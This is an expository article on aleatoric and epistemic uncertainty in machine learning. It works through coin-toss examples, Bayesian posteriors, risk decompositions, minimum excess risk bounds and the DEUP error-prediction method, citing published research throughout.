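# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in learned models, and what is lost when only one fitted model is kept

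## How a model is learned from data, and two ways it can be unsure

Machine learning extracts a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. The resulting predictions are uncertain, and researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty about an outcome remains even for someone who knows the true odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the odds, and more information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may think both meanings equally likely, as with the two sides of the coin, but a reference book could resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

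Someone tosses coin A twice and sees one head, then tosses coin B 1,000 times and sees 500 heads. The natural estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5 for both coins, although the estimate for B is based on 500 times as many tosses. Most training procedures likewise return one best-fitting model, with no record of how many others would have fitted nearly as well.

### Models, loss and risk

A model is a rule that takes a description of a case, the input, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, use the example of a detector. The input is the list of energies its sensors record, and the outcome is either an electron or a proton. A simulator supplies the training examples, each a list of energies with the right answer attached. The learner then searches a class of models for the one that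 predicts those answers best. The class might be all the functions that one neural network can compute with different values of its internal numbers, called weights.

"Best" needs a measure. A loss is a number that compares a prediction with the outcome that occurred, and it is larger for worse predictions. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The population risk of a model h is its average loss over the whole distribution from which the data come:

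R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here x is the input, y the outcome, ℓ the loss and E the average over that distribution. In practice nobody can compute this number, because the distribution is unknown. The learner has only N examples, and the average loss on those is the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training searches the class for the model with the lowest empirical risk. Neural networks usually do this by gradient descent, which calculates how the empirical risk responds to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the risk, and repeats. The search ends at the fitted model, written ĥ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that ĥ normally differs from h*, the model in the class with the lowest population risk, because the empirical risk only estimates the population risk. Part of a fitted model's success may come from chance features of the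 training examples, so Duarte and colleagues measure the loss again on separate test data. The loss is often higher there, and a large difference indicates overfitting.

Coin tossing fits the same scheme, except that there is no input. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) includes this case in its general framework. A model of a coin is a single number α, the chance of heads, and the model class contains every value from 0 to 1.

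### Log loss, entropy and variance

For a model that outputs probabilities, a common loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If a model gives a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads, its loss is 1 bit whichever side comes up. If it gives heads a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits if it lands tails.

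Log loss is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. Forecasting heads with probability 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits per toss, the lowest possible. Forecasting 0.5 gives 1 bit. Duarte and colleagues show more generally that, with no limit on the class of models, the model that minimises population risk under log loss returns the true probability of the outcome given the input. Under squared loss, (y − h(x))², the minimiser returns the average outcome given the input, which is the same probability if the outcomes are coded 0 and 1.

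The floor of 0.47 bits is the entropy of the bent coin. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome, and it is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin with two heads. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is for someone who has the right probabilities, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman place it closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to a lack of knowledge. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a similar measure for numerical outcomes. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, a fair coin has a variance of 0.25 and the bent coin 0.09.

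### Prior and posterior for the two coins

When half the tosses are heads, the empirical risk of a candidate α under log loss is −½ log₂ α − ½ log₂(1 − α). Its minimum is 1 bit, at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.6 it is 1.03 bits. These values are the same for 2 tosses and for 1,000 because the empirical risk is an average. Training returns 0.5 for both coin A and coin B.

Bayesian statistics works with the whole class of candidate models. It starts from a prior, which gives each candidate a probability before the data come in. Bayes' rule then multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. These new probabilities are the posterior. For a candidate h and data D, p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h).

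If the only candidates are α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, with equal prior probability, coin A's two tosses barely distinguish them. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if α is 0.5, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if α is 0.6, so the posterior is 51% for 0.5 and 49% for 0.6. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 0.96. Coin B's tosses included 500 such pairs, so the odds that its α is 0.6 are 0.96 to the power of 500, or about 1 to 730 million.

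The arithmetic is just as simple with the full range of candidates if the prior is uniform, meaning that it treats every value of α as equally likely. After k heads and m tails, the posterior is a Beta(k + 1, m + 1) distribution, whose height at α is proportional to αᵏ(1 − α)ᵐ. The posterior is Beta(2, 2) for coin A and Beta(501, 501) for coin B. Both are centred on 0.5, but the curve for B is much narrower. The probability that the true chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is only 30% for A and practically 100% for B.

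A plug-in prediction treats the fitted model as the true one, so it gives the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads for either coin. An averaged prediction averages the forecasts of all the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Under the uniform prior, this average is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n tosses, which is 2/4 for coin A and 501/1,002 for coin B, or 0.5 both times. The two methods agree on A and B because the heads and tails balance. But after one toss that lands heads, the plug-in prediction for another head is 1 and the averaged prediction is 2/3. *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014) describes epistemic uncertainty as "averaged out" in an averaged prediction, since a person who finds every value of α equally likely and a person who is certain that the coin is fair both arrive at 1/2.

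The two states of knowledge are still very different. Someone who has watched coin B knows its odds almost exactly, and is unsure of the next toss only because those odds make it unpredictable. Another thousand tosses would teach this person very little. Someone who has watched coin A cannot tell whether it is fair, favours heads three to one or favours tails three to one, so 0.5 is the midpoint of a wide range of plausible values. Another thousand tosses would show which of the three is right.

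The contrast depends on the prior. Someone who takes coin A out of their own pocket has good reason to think it nearly fair before the first toss, and one head in two tosses is consistent with that. Their uncertainty about the next toss of A is almost entirely aleatoric, as it is for B. The uniform prior suits a coin of unknown make. Senge and colleagues concede that a suitable prior is often hard to specify in realistic problems.

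### Where the two words come from

Chabridon (2020) traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of a die, and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. The two terms reflect an old ambiguity in the word "probability", which can mean either the frequency of an event or a degree of belief. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), argued that the modern concept appeared around 1660 with both meanings already in it. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, recounts his explanation that an older sense of "probable", as what authorities vouch for, merged with a new idea that things themselves could serve as evidence. She also reports that Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell had found the same concept of evidence centuries earlier, in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, an objection whose force Hacking later acknowledged. It challenges his date and his explanation,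 but not the claim that "probability" has two meanings.

A die shows both senses. Before the throw, the result is a matter of chance. Once the die has landed under a cover, the result is fixed and we just don't know it. The example comes from Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, a page by a Cambridge statistics programme. The page also retells a puzzle of Laplace's that resembles coin A. Someone hands you a coin and tells you that it is biased, but not which way. Your degree of belief in heads is ½, since you have no reason to favour either side, but the coin's own probability of heads is certainly not ½.

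Engineers who assess risk put the two words to practical use. Gruber and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Hora for the proposal that total uncertainty decomposes into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Hora already argued that a clear and unique separation is often impossible. The safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in the United States, attempted such a separation the same year. Helton, Martell and Tierney (2000) describe it in *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*. The assessors classed disruptions that might strike the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years as aleatory, and their own inability to determine many of the inputs to their calculations precisely as epistemic. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds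 often occur together. They give the example of wind on a building, which is random, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from historical records, and the estimate improves as the records grow.

Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning with a medical problem. Their data described 1,199 patients with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease, and their method gave each patient separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. As the training set grew, the average epistemic score fell, while the aleatoric score rose a little and then stayed at about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The epistemic score was much higher for a classifier that estimated the risk of each of 32 patient types separately than for logistic regression, whose stronger assumptions leave less to be learned from the data. They wanted two scores because a doctor who knows that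 her doubt comes from unfamiliarity with a disease can consult the literature or ask a colleague before she decides.

Three years later, Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to deep neural networks that label images and estimate distances in them. To capture epistemic uncertainty, they put a prior over the network's weights and approximated the posterior, which is too hard to compute exactly. To capture aleatoric uncertainty in the distance estimates, they had the network output a noise level along with the estimate for each pixel. They concluded that large image datasets remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, so modelling the noise is more effective. But the noise level alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

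According to Gruber and colleagues, the meaning of "epistemic" has narrowed over time. For Hora, the missing knowledge could be expert judgement, further variables or the right kind of model. Researchers who use deep networks tend to assume that these flexible models can represent the true relationship, so only the right weights are missing, and more training data can supply them. Gruber and colleagues reject this assumption because it requires every relevant input to be available and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications.

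## Aleatoric uncertainty: what cannot be reduced, and relative to what

Someone who has watched coin B land 1,000 times still cannot be sure how the next toss will land. Likewise, a learner with unlimited data cannot be sure of an outcome that its inputs do not determine. Among cases with input x, outcomes follow a true distribution, written p(y | x). Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of this distribution, meaning a variance above zero or, if the outcomes are categories, an entropy above zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes it as the uncertainty that a person who knew p(y | x) perfectly would still face.

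Neither description mentions a training set. Coin A's aleatoric uncertainty depends on its odds, not on how often anyone has tossed it. It is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0.81 bits if the coin favours one side three to one. Two tosses cannot show which figure is right. A person who does not know the odds therefore does not know how much of their uncertainty is aleatoric. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, take this point from later work by Hüllermeier.

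### The loss of the ideal predictor

Aleatoric uncertainty can also be defined as the average loss of the ideal predictor, f*. This predictor gives the best possible prediction for every input, but some loss remains because outcomes vary. For the two most common loss functions, the remaining loss equals the spread of the true distribution.

Take squared loss first. Suppose a model predicts the number c for an input x whose average outcome is μ(x). Its expected loss splits into two terms:

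E[(y − c)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (c − μ(x))²

Only the squared difference between c and μ(x) depends on the prediction, and it is zero when c = μ(x). The ideal predictor's remaining error is the variance.

For log loss, suppose the true distribution is p and the model forecasts q:

E[−log₂ q(y) | x] = H(p) + Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y))

H(p) is the entropy. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q = p. For the bent coin, a forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit per toss, of which 0.47 bits are entropy and 0.53 bits come from the wrong forecast. The ideal predictor's population risk is the average entropy over all inputs under log loss, and the average variance under squared loss.

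The amount of aleatoric uncertainty depends on the loss. Under a loss that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the ideal predictor names the most likely outcome and fails whenever another one occurs. With three outcomes, it fails half the time whether their probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Under log loss, the aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy, which is 1 bit in the first case and 1.5 bits in the second. Both measures are zero exactly when the input determines the outcome.

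### Inputs that the model lacks

Most definitions add that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example to show that this depends on which features are available. Two classes of points overlap along a single feature, and within the overlap even the ideal predictor cannot be certain of the class. Adding a second feature separates the classes, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty even though the cases themselves have not changed. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty.

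Gruber and colleagues make the effect of a missing feature exact with the law of total variance. If z is the feature that the model lacks, then

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z)] + E[(μ(x, z) − μ(x))²]

where both averages run over the values that z takes among cases with input x. The variance that the poorer model faces is the average variance with z known, plus the average squared error that comes from ignoring z.

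A drawer holds eight two-headed coins and two fair ones, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. For an onlooker who cannot see the coin, the chance of heads is 0.9 and the variance is 0.09, the same as for the bent coin. For an onlooker who can see it, the variance is 0 if the coin is two-headed and 0.25 if it is fair, or 0.05 on average. The difference of 0.04 is the average squared distance between each coin's chance of heads and 0.9.

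Looking at the coin reduces the noise on average, but in the two draws out of ten that produce a fair coin, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Gruber and colleagues stress that a model that lacks a feature may understate the noise in some cases and overstate it in others, even if its predictions are right on average. Their examples of missing features include colour in black-and-white photographs and radar in self-driving cars.

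Taken far enough, this reasoning calls the standard examples of chance into question. A bettor treats a coin toss as noise, but to a physicist it is a problem in mechanics. Gruber and colleagues say that if every relevant physical quantity were measured, the roll of a die would be deterministic and its aleatoric uncertainty would be zero. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates practical irreducibility, which holds relative to a model that leaves out microscopic detail, from fundamental irreducibility, which follows from physical law. The roll of a die is irreducible only in the practical sense, while radioactive decay is fundamentally irreducible, so no richer model would predict when an atom decays. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but even they offer no measurement that would predict the moment of decay.

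Machine learning practitioners rarely need to settle that question. Gruber and colleagues observe that people who believe in a deterministic world and people who do not can agree that, in nearly all applications, the recorded inputs do not determine the outcome. The bettor's 1 bit is correct for someone who has not measured the throw, whether or not a measurement was possible.

Disagreement among human labellers is harder to classify. Suppose there are two photographs, each of which three quarters of labellers call a cat and one quarter call a fox. In one, the animal is a blur, and careful people disagree about it. The other shows an obvious cat, but half of the labellers are careless and pick one of the two answers at random. If the input is the photograph and the outcome is the label, the entropy is 0.81 bits in both cases. If the input also includes the labeller's identity, the entropy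 for the blurred photograph stays at 0.81 bits, because every labeller has the same three-in-four chance of answering "cat". For the clear photograph, it falls to 0 for a careful labeller and rises to 1 bit for a careless one, an average of 0.5 bits. If the outcome is the animal itself rather than the label, the clear photograph has no aleatoric uncertainty.

Gruber and colleagues treat the labeller's identity as an omitted variable of this kind, and add that it may matter even when it does not help predict the outcome. Suppose two people guess ages from photographs and both are right on average, but one person's errors have a variance of 4 and the other's have a variance of 100. Knowing who made the guess does not change the best prediction under squared loss, so ordinary training would ignore that feature even though the noise variance differs by a factor of 25.

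### Doubts that a question can remove

Someone could object that these examples change the problem itself, because adding a feature changes the set of possible inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues chose the chatbot example to avoid this objection. A chatbot's input is the conversation so far, a string of text. Another exchange makes the string longer but doesn't change the set of possible strings.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without saying in which country. If half of the people who would write these words want one date and half want another, the true distribution of right answers has an entropy of 1 bit. More training cannot lower it, because the question doesn't specify the country. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, and the reply may reduce the entropy to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Min and colleagues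 that ambiguities like this one affect 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

Kirchhof and colleagues see equally good reasons to call the chatbot's uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. At a fixed turn, nothing in the conversation can resolve the uncertainty, so it is aleatoric. On this view, a follow-up question does not reduce it, but replaces the input with a new one that has its own, smaller uncertainty. However, the chatbot can ask a question or look something up, so one can also call the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic.

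Under both readings, the uncertainty is 1 bit before the user replies and 0 bits after. They differ on whether asking the user counts as a way to reduce uncertainty, and the answer depends on what the chatbot can do. A chatbot that must answer at once cannot remove the 1 bit. Neither can one whose user does not know the missing fact, a possibility that Kirchhof and colleagues also raise.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

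Features and questions change the information a model has about a case. A separate dispute concerns models too simple to use the information they already have. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, and ask whether the error that remains after unlimited training is aleatoric.

Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and let y equal x² plus noise with variance 0.01. Under squared loss, the best straight line is flat because the curve is symmetric about zero, and its height is 1/3, the average of x². The line's squared distance from the curve averages 4/45, or about 0.089, so its population risk is about 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099. A learner restricted to straight lines cannot do better, however much data it has.

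Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk of the best model in the class, which is 0.099. Others count only the variance of the true distribution, which is 0.01. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.31 and 0.1, so a user who relied on the larger figure would think the process about three times as noisy as it is.

If the learner can also use curves of the form a + bx + cx², the best model in the class becomes the true curve, and the best-in-class figure drops from 0.099 to 0.01. The richer class doesn't change the true distribution, whose variance stays at 0.01, because x² can be computed from x and so adds no new measurement. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of overlapping classes, by contrast, the second feature changed the true distribution that the learner faced.

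Kirchhof and colleagues trace the argument for the best-in-class definition to a requirement, stated by Bengs and colleagues in 2022, that all epistemic uncertainty should disappear as the sample grows without limit. The line's 0.089 does not disappear, so if all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, it would have to be aleatoric. But Schweighofer and colleagues, whom Kirchhof and colleagues quote as users of this definition, say that it assumes the model class can represent the true distribution accurately. Where that assumption holds, the best model in the class is the ideal predictor and the two definitions give the same number. They differ only where the assumption fails, as it does for the line.

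Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the error from an unsuitable model class as epistemic uncertainty, because choosing a better class can reduce it. The definition through p(y | x) gives the same result, since someone who knew the true distribution would know the curve and avoid the class gap of 0.089. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who treat such error as irreducible may never look for the better model that would remove it.

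### A label that the modeller chooses

Engineers met these difficulties before machine learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the paper's remark that an uncertainty may be "aleatory" in one model and "epistemic" in another.

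This account covers every case so far. The toss is aleatory for the bettor and epistemic for a physicist with a high-speed camera. The error of the straight line is aleatory for an analyst committed to lines and epistemic for one willing to try curves. The doubt about the country is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking, and becomes epistemic again if the chatbot has another question to ask. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is a subjective choice that only indicates which uncertainties a modeller is trying to reduce.

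That conclusion confuses choosing a question with choosing its answer. The modeller chooses the inputs, the outcome and the population of cases, but once these are fixed, the spread of p(y | x) is a matter of fact. The variance is 0.09 for an onlooker who cannot see which coin came out of the drawer, and 0.05 on average for one who can. The population must also be stable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that if someone may swap the coin between tosses, or if the toss may suddenly have a third outcome such as "invalid", we can no longer tell from past tosses what to expect.

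The same holds for the actions that might reduce the uncertainty. Suppose two modellers have the same data and are both free to inspect the coin, but only one realises that inspection would help. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's wording, the uncertainty is epistemic for that modeller and aleatory for the other. If the label is instead defined relative to a stated list of permitted actions, it does not depend on what either modeller foresees, and the one who sees no way to reduce the uncertainty is mistaken.

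Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, states this idea mathematically. He argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove. His counterexample can be restated with two coins. One is known to be fair and supplies all the training data. The other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and has never been tossed. The task is to predict its first toss. The fair coin's results are unrelated to the other coin, so a million more of them would leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty, while a single toss of the other coin would remove it. Someone who knew which kind of coin it was could predict the toss with certainty, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric, even though more training data would not reduce it.

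Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the ways in which someone may acquire data. He divides uncertainty into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part that more of the same data would remove, and an epistemic part that only data from elsewhere would remove. The counterexample is extreme, because the training data never include the second coin. Young also analyses a version in which a small share of the data comes from that coin. More data then help eventually, but the number of samples required grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one toss in a million involves the second coin, the learner will almost certainly learn nothing about it from a thousand tosses.

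Where an uncertainty comes from is thus a separate question from whether someone can reduce it, an observation Young credits to a 2023 survey by Baan and colleagues. Doubt about the untossed coin comes from ignorance, but the permitted data cannot reduce it. When the user doesn't name the country, the question as written has a spread of right answers, which asking the user one question may remove. "Irreducible" is therefore a poor definition of aleatoric uncertainty. It is better to define it as the spread of p(y | x) for stated inputs and to list the actions available to reduce it separately.

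The label also has consequences that a modeller cannot choose. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen emphasise that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies it may miss this dependence. An analyst who treats the doubt about each toss of coin A as pure chance puts the probability of ten heads in a row at 1 in 1,024. But the tosses share one unknown chance of heads, and a coin that favours heads does so on every toss. Under the uniform prior, after one head and one tail, the correct figure is 1 in 26. For coin B, whose odds are known almost exactly, it is about 1 in 980. Similarly, the parts of a structure may all fail together if they share an unknown weakness.

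Other researchers in engineering risk question whether the classification is useful. The United States National Academies, reviewing guidance on earthquake hazards, called it undesirable that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analyst selects, and questioned how much users need the distinction to make decisions. PNNL, an American national laboratory, reports that some risk analysts consider an ambiguous label unimportant if it does not affect the insights used to make a decision. The laboratory set out to test this view by relabelling the uncertainties in an analysis and checking whether the insights changed.

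The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, which shares much of its argument with Kirchhof and colleagues, recommends that researchers look for the specific sources of an uncertainty instead of classifying it as aleatoric or epistemic. It cites Baan and colleagues' list of eleven such sources in language processing. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep both terms, which they consider useful for choosing what data to collect next, as long as anyone who uses them defines them precisely.

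## Epistemic uncertainty: the distance between the fitted model and the best one

A fitted model usually has a higher loss than the ideal predictor, and better knowledge would have prevented the excess. The excess arises because the model class leaves out the ideal predictor or because there was too little data to find the best model in that class.

### Noise, class gap and estimation gap

These two causes split the population risk of the fitted model into three terms:

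R(ĥ) = R(f*) + [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)]

R(f*) is the noise, the loss that remains even for the ideal predictor. R(h*) − R(f*) is the class gap, the extra risk from searching only within the class. R(ĥ) − R(h*) is the estimation gap, the extra risk from choosing a model using a finite sample. Neither gap can be negative, because no predictor has a lower risk than f* and no model in the class has a lower risk than h*.

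For the straight line fitted to the curve x², the noise is 0.01 and the class gap is 0.089. Fitting the line to 100 examples by least squares adds an estimation gap of about 0.0025 on average, by the standard large-sample formula. With 10,000 examples, that gap falls to 0.000025, but the population risk is still 0.099, almost ten times the noise. Fitting curves of the form a + bx + cx² to 100 examples leaves no class gap and an estimation gap of about 0.0003.

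A richer class increases the estimation gap when the simpler one was good enough. If the truth had been a straight line with the same noise, both classes would have contained it, and the estimation gap after 100 examples would have been 0.0002 for the line and 0.0003 for the curve, which has one more coefficient to estimate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect flexible methods such as neural networks to have almost no class gap and a large estimation gap, especially when data are sparse. They doubt that anyone can quantify the class gap in practice, because that would require representing uncertainty about which of many possible classes is right.

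The published names for these gaps are confusingly similar. Learning theory speaks of approximation error and estimation error. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, for instance, describes a learner with a fixed approximation error and an estimation error that vanishes as the data grow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation" for the other gap:

| Distance | Hüllermeier and Waegeman | Learning theory |
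|---|---|---|
| From ĥ to h* (estimation gap) | approximation uncertainty | estimation error |
| From h* to f* (class gap) | model uncertainty | approximation error |

So with unlimited data, "approximation uncertainty" disappears but "approximation error" remains. Waegeman has used both sets of terms. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) follow learning theory and call the distance from h* to f* the approximation error.

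"Excess risk" has two meanings as well. Xu compares the fitted model with h*, so his excess risk is the estimation gap alone. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) compare the fitted model with f*, so their excess risk is the sum of both gaps. They propose this sum as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### A gap and uncertainty about a gap

If coin A is fair, the trained model's forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, and the class gap and the estimation gap are both zero. If the coin instead favours one side three to one, the same forecast has an expected loss of 1 bit per toss, compared with 0.81 bits for the best possible forecast, so the gap is 0.19 bits. The gap depends on the coin as well as the fitted model, and the two tosses in the training data are too few to determine its size.

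The learner can calculate only an expected gap, averaged over the posterior. Under the uniform prior, this is 0.16 bits for coin A and 0.0007 bits for coin B. If both coins are fair, their actual gaps are equal, and only the learner's knowledge differs. Conversely, a learner who is certain from the start that a coin is fair expects a gap of zero, but if the coin has two heads, the actual gap is 1 bit.

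*Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (Futami, Iwata and colleagues, 2022) examines how well such calculated figures approximate the real excess risk. Nobody can compute the real excess risk for a new input, because it depends on the unknown distribution of outcomes. Practitioners instead compute how much the predictions of different candidate models vary, or a related quantity called mutual information, which for coin A is the 0.16 bits above. Futami and colleagues prove that these figures equal an excess risk only in a hypothetical setting where the true model is itself a random draw from the learner's posterior.

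For squared loss, they also relate the variance to the real excess risk, provided that the class contains the true average outcome for each input. The average excess risk of models drawn at random from the posterior equals the variance of their predictions plus the excess risk of the averaged prediction. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the variance for coin A is 0.05. If the coin is fair, the averaged prediction of 0.5 has no excess risk, so the average excess risk of the drawn models is 0.05. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the variance is still 0.05, but the averaged prediction has an excess risk of 0.4², or 0.16, so the average for the drawn models is 0.21.

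The average excess risk of the drawn models is therefore at least as large as the variance. The excess risk of the averaged prediction can be smaller than the variance. It was below 0.05 for the fair coin and above 0.05 for the biased one.

### Minimum excess risk

Instead of asking about one coin, Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, average over all the coins that the prior allows. They suppose that the true parameters, W, are a draw from the prior. The model with those parameters then generates n training examples, Zⁿ, and a new case with input X and outcome Y. The minimum excess risk is

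MER = R(Y | X, Zⁿ) − R(Y | X, W)

Each R is the lowest expected loss that any prediction rule can reach if it knows the variables to the right of the bar. R(Y | X, W) is the loss of the best rule that knows the true parameters, and Xu and Raginsky identify it with aleatoric uncertainty. The MER is the extra loss of the best rule that has only the data, and they call this the minimum epistemic uncertainty. It does not depend on the training algorithm, because both terms are minima over all possible rules.

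More data cannot increase the MER. A rule that receives n + 1 examples can ignore the last one, so its best expected loss is no higher than with n examples, and the loss with known parameters does not depend on the data. Xu and Raginsky criticise an earlier definition that compared the rule that knows the parameters with one that has seen no data. On that definition, every coin under the uniform prior has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.28 bits, whether after two tosses or 1,000.

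The guarantee holds only on average over the data sets that might occur, so one surprising observation can still make a learner less certain. Suppose a box holds 98 two-headed coins, one fair coin and one two-tailed coin, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. Before the first toss, the expected gap is 0.10 bits. If the coin lands tails, it is either fair or two-tailed, and the expected gap for its next toss rises to 0.32 bits. But tails comes up only 1.5% of the time, and after heads the gap falls to 0.02 bits, so one toss reduces the gap to about 0.025 bits on average.

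Xu and Raginsky also calculate how fast the MER falls. For log loss and a model with d parameters, it shrinks like d/(2n), in units called nats, which come from using natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The proof requires, among other things, that the predicted probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and that different parameters give different distributions. A coin has one parameter, so its gap should be about 1/(2n). Under the uniform prior, the exact value is easy to compute:

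| Tosses | Exact MER (nats) | 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0385 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00483 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000498 | 0.0005 |

The approximation is poor after two tosses but accurate to within half a percent after 1,000. It works here even though the uniform prior violates one of the theorem's conditions, which excludes priors that reach 0 and 1.

The results for other losses follow from the one for log loss. If outcomes never exceed b in absolute value, the MER under squared loss is at most 2b² times the MER under log loss, so it is also of order d/n. Under a loss that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the MER is at most the square root of half the MER under log loss, which gives the slower rate √(d/n). If there is no noise, so the input and the parameters fully determine the outcome, the rate for this loss improves to d/n. In that case d is the class's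 VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way.

These rates are upper bounds, and the coin shows how loose they can be. Under the 0–1 loss, the learner bets on whichever side has come up more often. After 1,000 tosses, the square-root bound on the MER is 0.016, but the exact value is 1/(4 × 1,001), or 0.00025. The exact value is much smaller because the learner is likely to bet on the wrong side only when the coin is nearly fair, and then the mistake raises the expected loss only slightly. Xu and Raginsky left lower bounds as an open problem, though they report that later work proved one of order d/n for some cases.

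For a large neural network, d/n is of little use because d may be far greater than n. Networks also violate the condition that different parameters give different distributions, since swapping all the weights of two hidden units doesn't change the output. Xu and Raginsky point out that a bound based on how well the data determine the function, instead of the weights, can be much tighter for such models.

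The theory also assumes that the prior is right and that the true model belongs to the class, so there is no class gap. Xu and Raginsky extend the theory to a learner that does not know which of several families contains the true model, for example straight lines or curves. A wrong guess about the family adds to the bound, but this addition vanishes with more data because one of the families is correct. If the learner considers only lines and the truth is a curve, the gap of 0.089 remains, and the MER does not include it.

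### Predicting the excess risk at one input

All the risks so far are averages over inputs, but people usually want to know how far to trust one prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who cares about the reliability of her own test result, not the test's average reliability. The best straight line has an average excess risk of 0.089, but its excess risk varies widely with x. The line has a constant height of 1/3, so it crosses the curve x² at about x = ±0.58, where its excess risk is zero. The excess risk is 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.44 at the ends of the range.

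At a single input, the estimation gap can be negative. A line fitted to a small sample might pass through 0.30 at x = 0, which is closer to the true value of 0 than the best line's 1/3. The fitted model then has lower error at that input than the best model in the class, though it does worse on average. Excess risk relative to the ideal predictor is not negative at any input, so it is safer to estimate for individual inputs.

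Lahlou and colleagues estimate excess risk with Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), which trains a second model to predict the errors of the first. In the simplest version, the learner trains the main model, records its loss on each example in a held-out set, and trains the second model to predict those losses from the inputs. Each loss is a noisy measurement, but training with squared error makes the second model estimate the expected loss at each input. The learner then subtracts an estimate of the noise at that input to get the estimated excess risk.

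If the process is known to have no noise, the amount to subtract is zero. If someone can measure the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists do with replicate experiments, the spread of the measurements gives an estimate of the noise. If neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues suggest subtracting nothing and treating the predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate can still rank inputs sensibly as long as the noise is similar everywhere.

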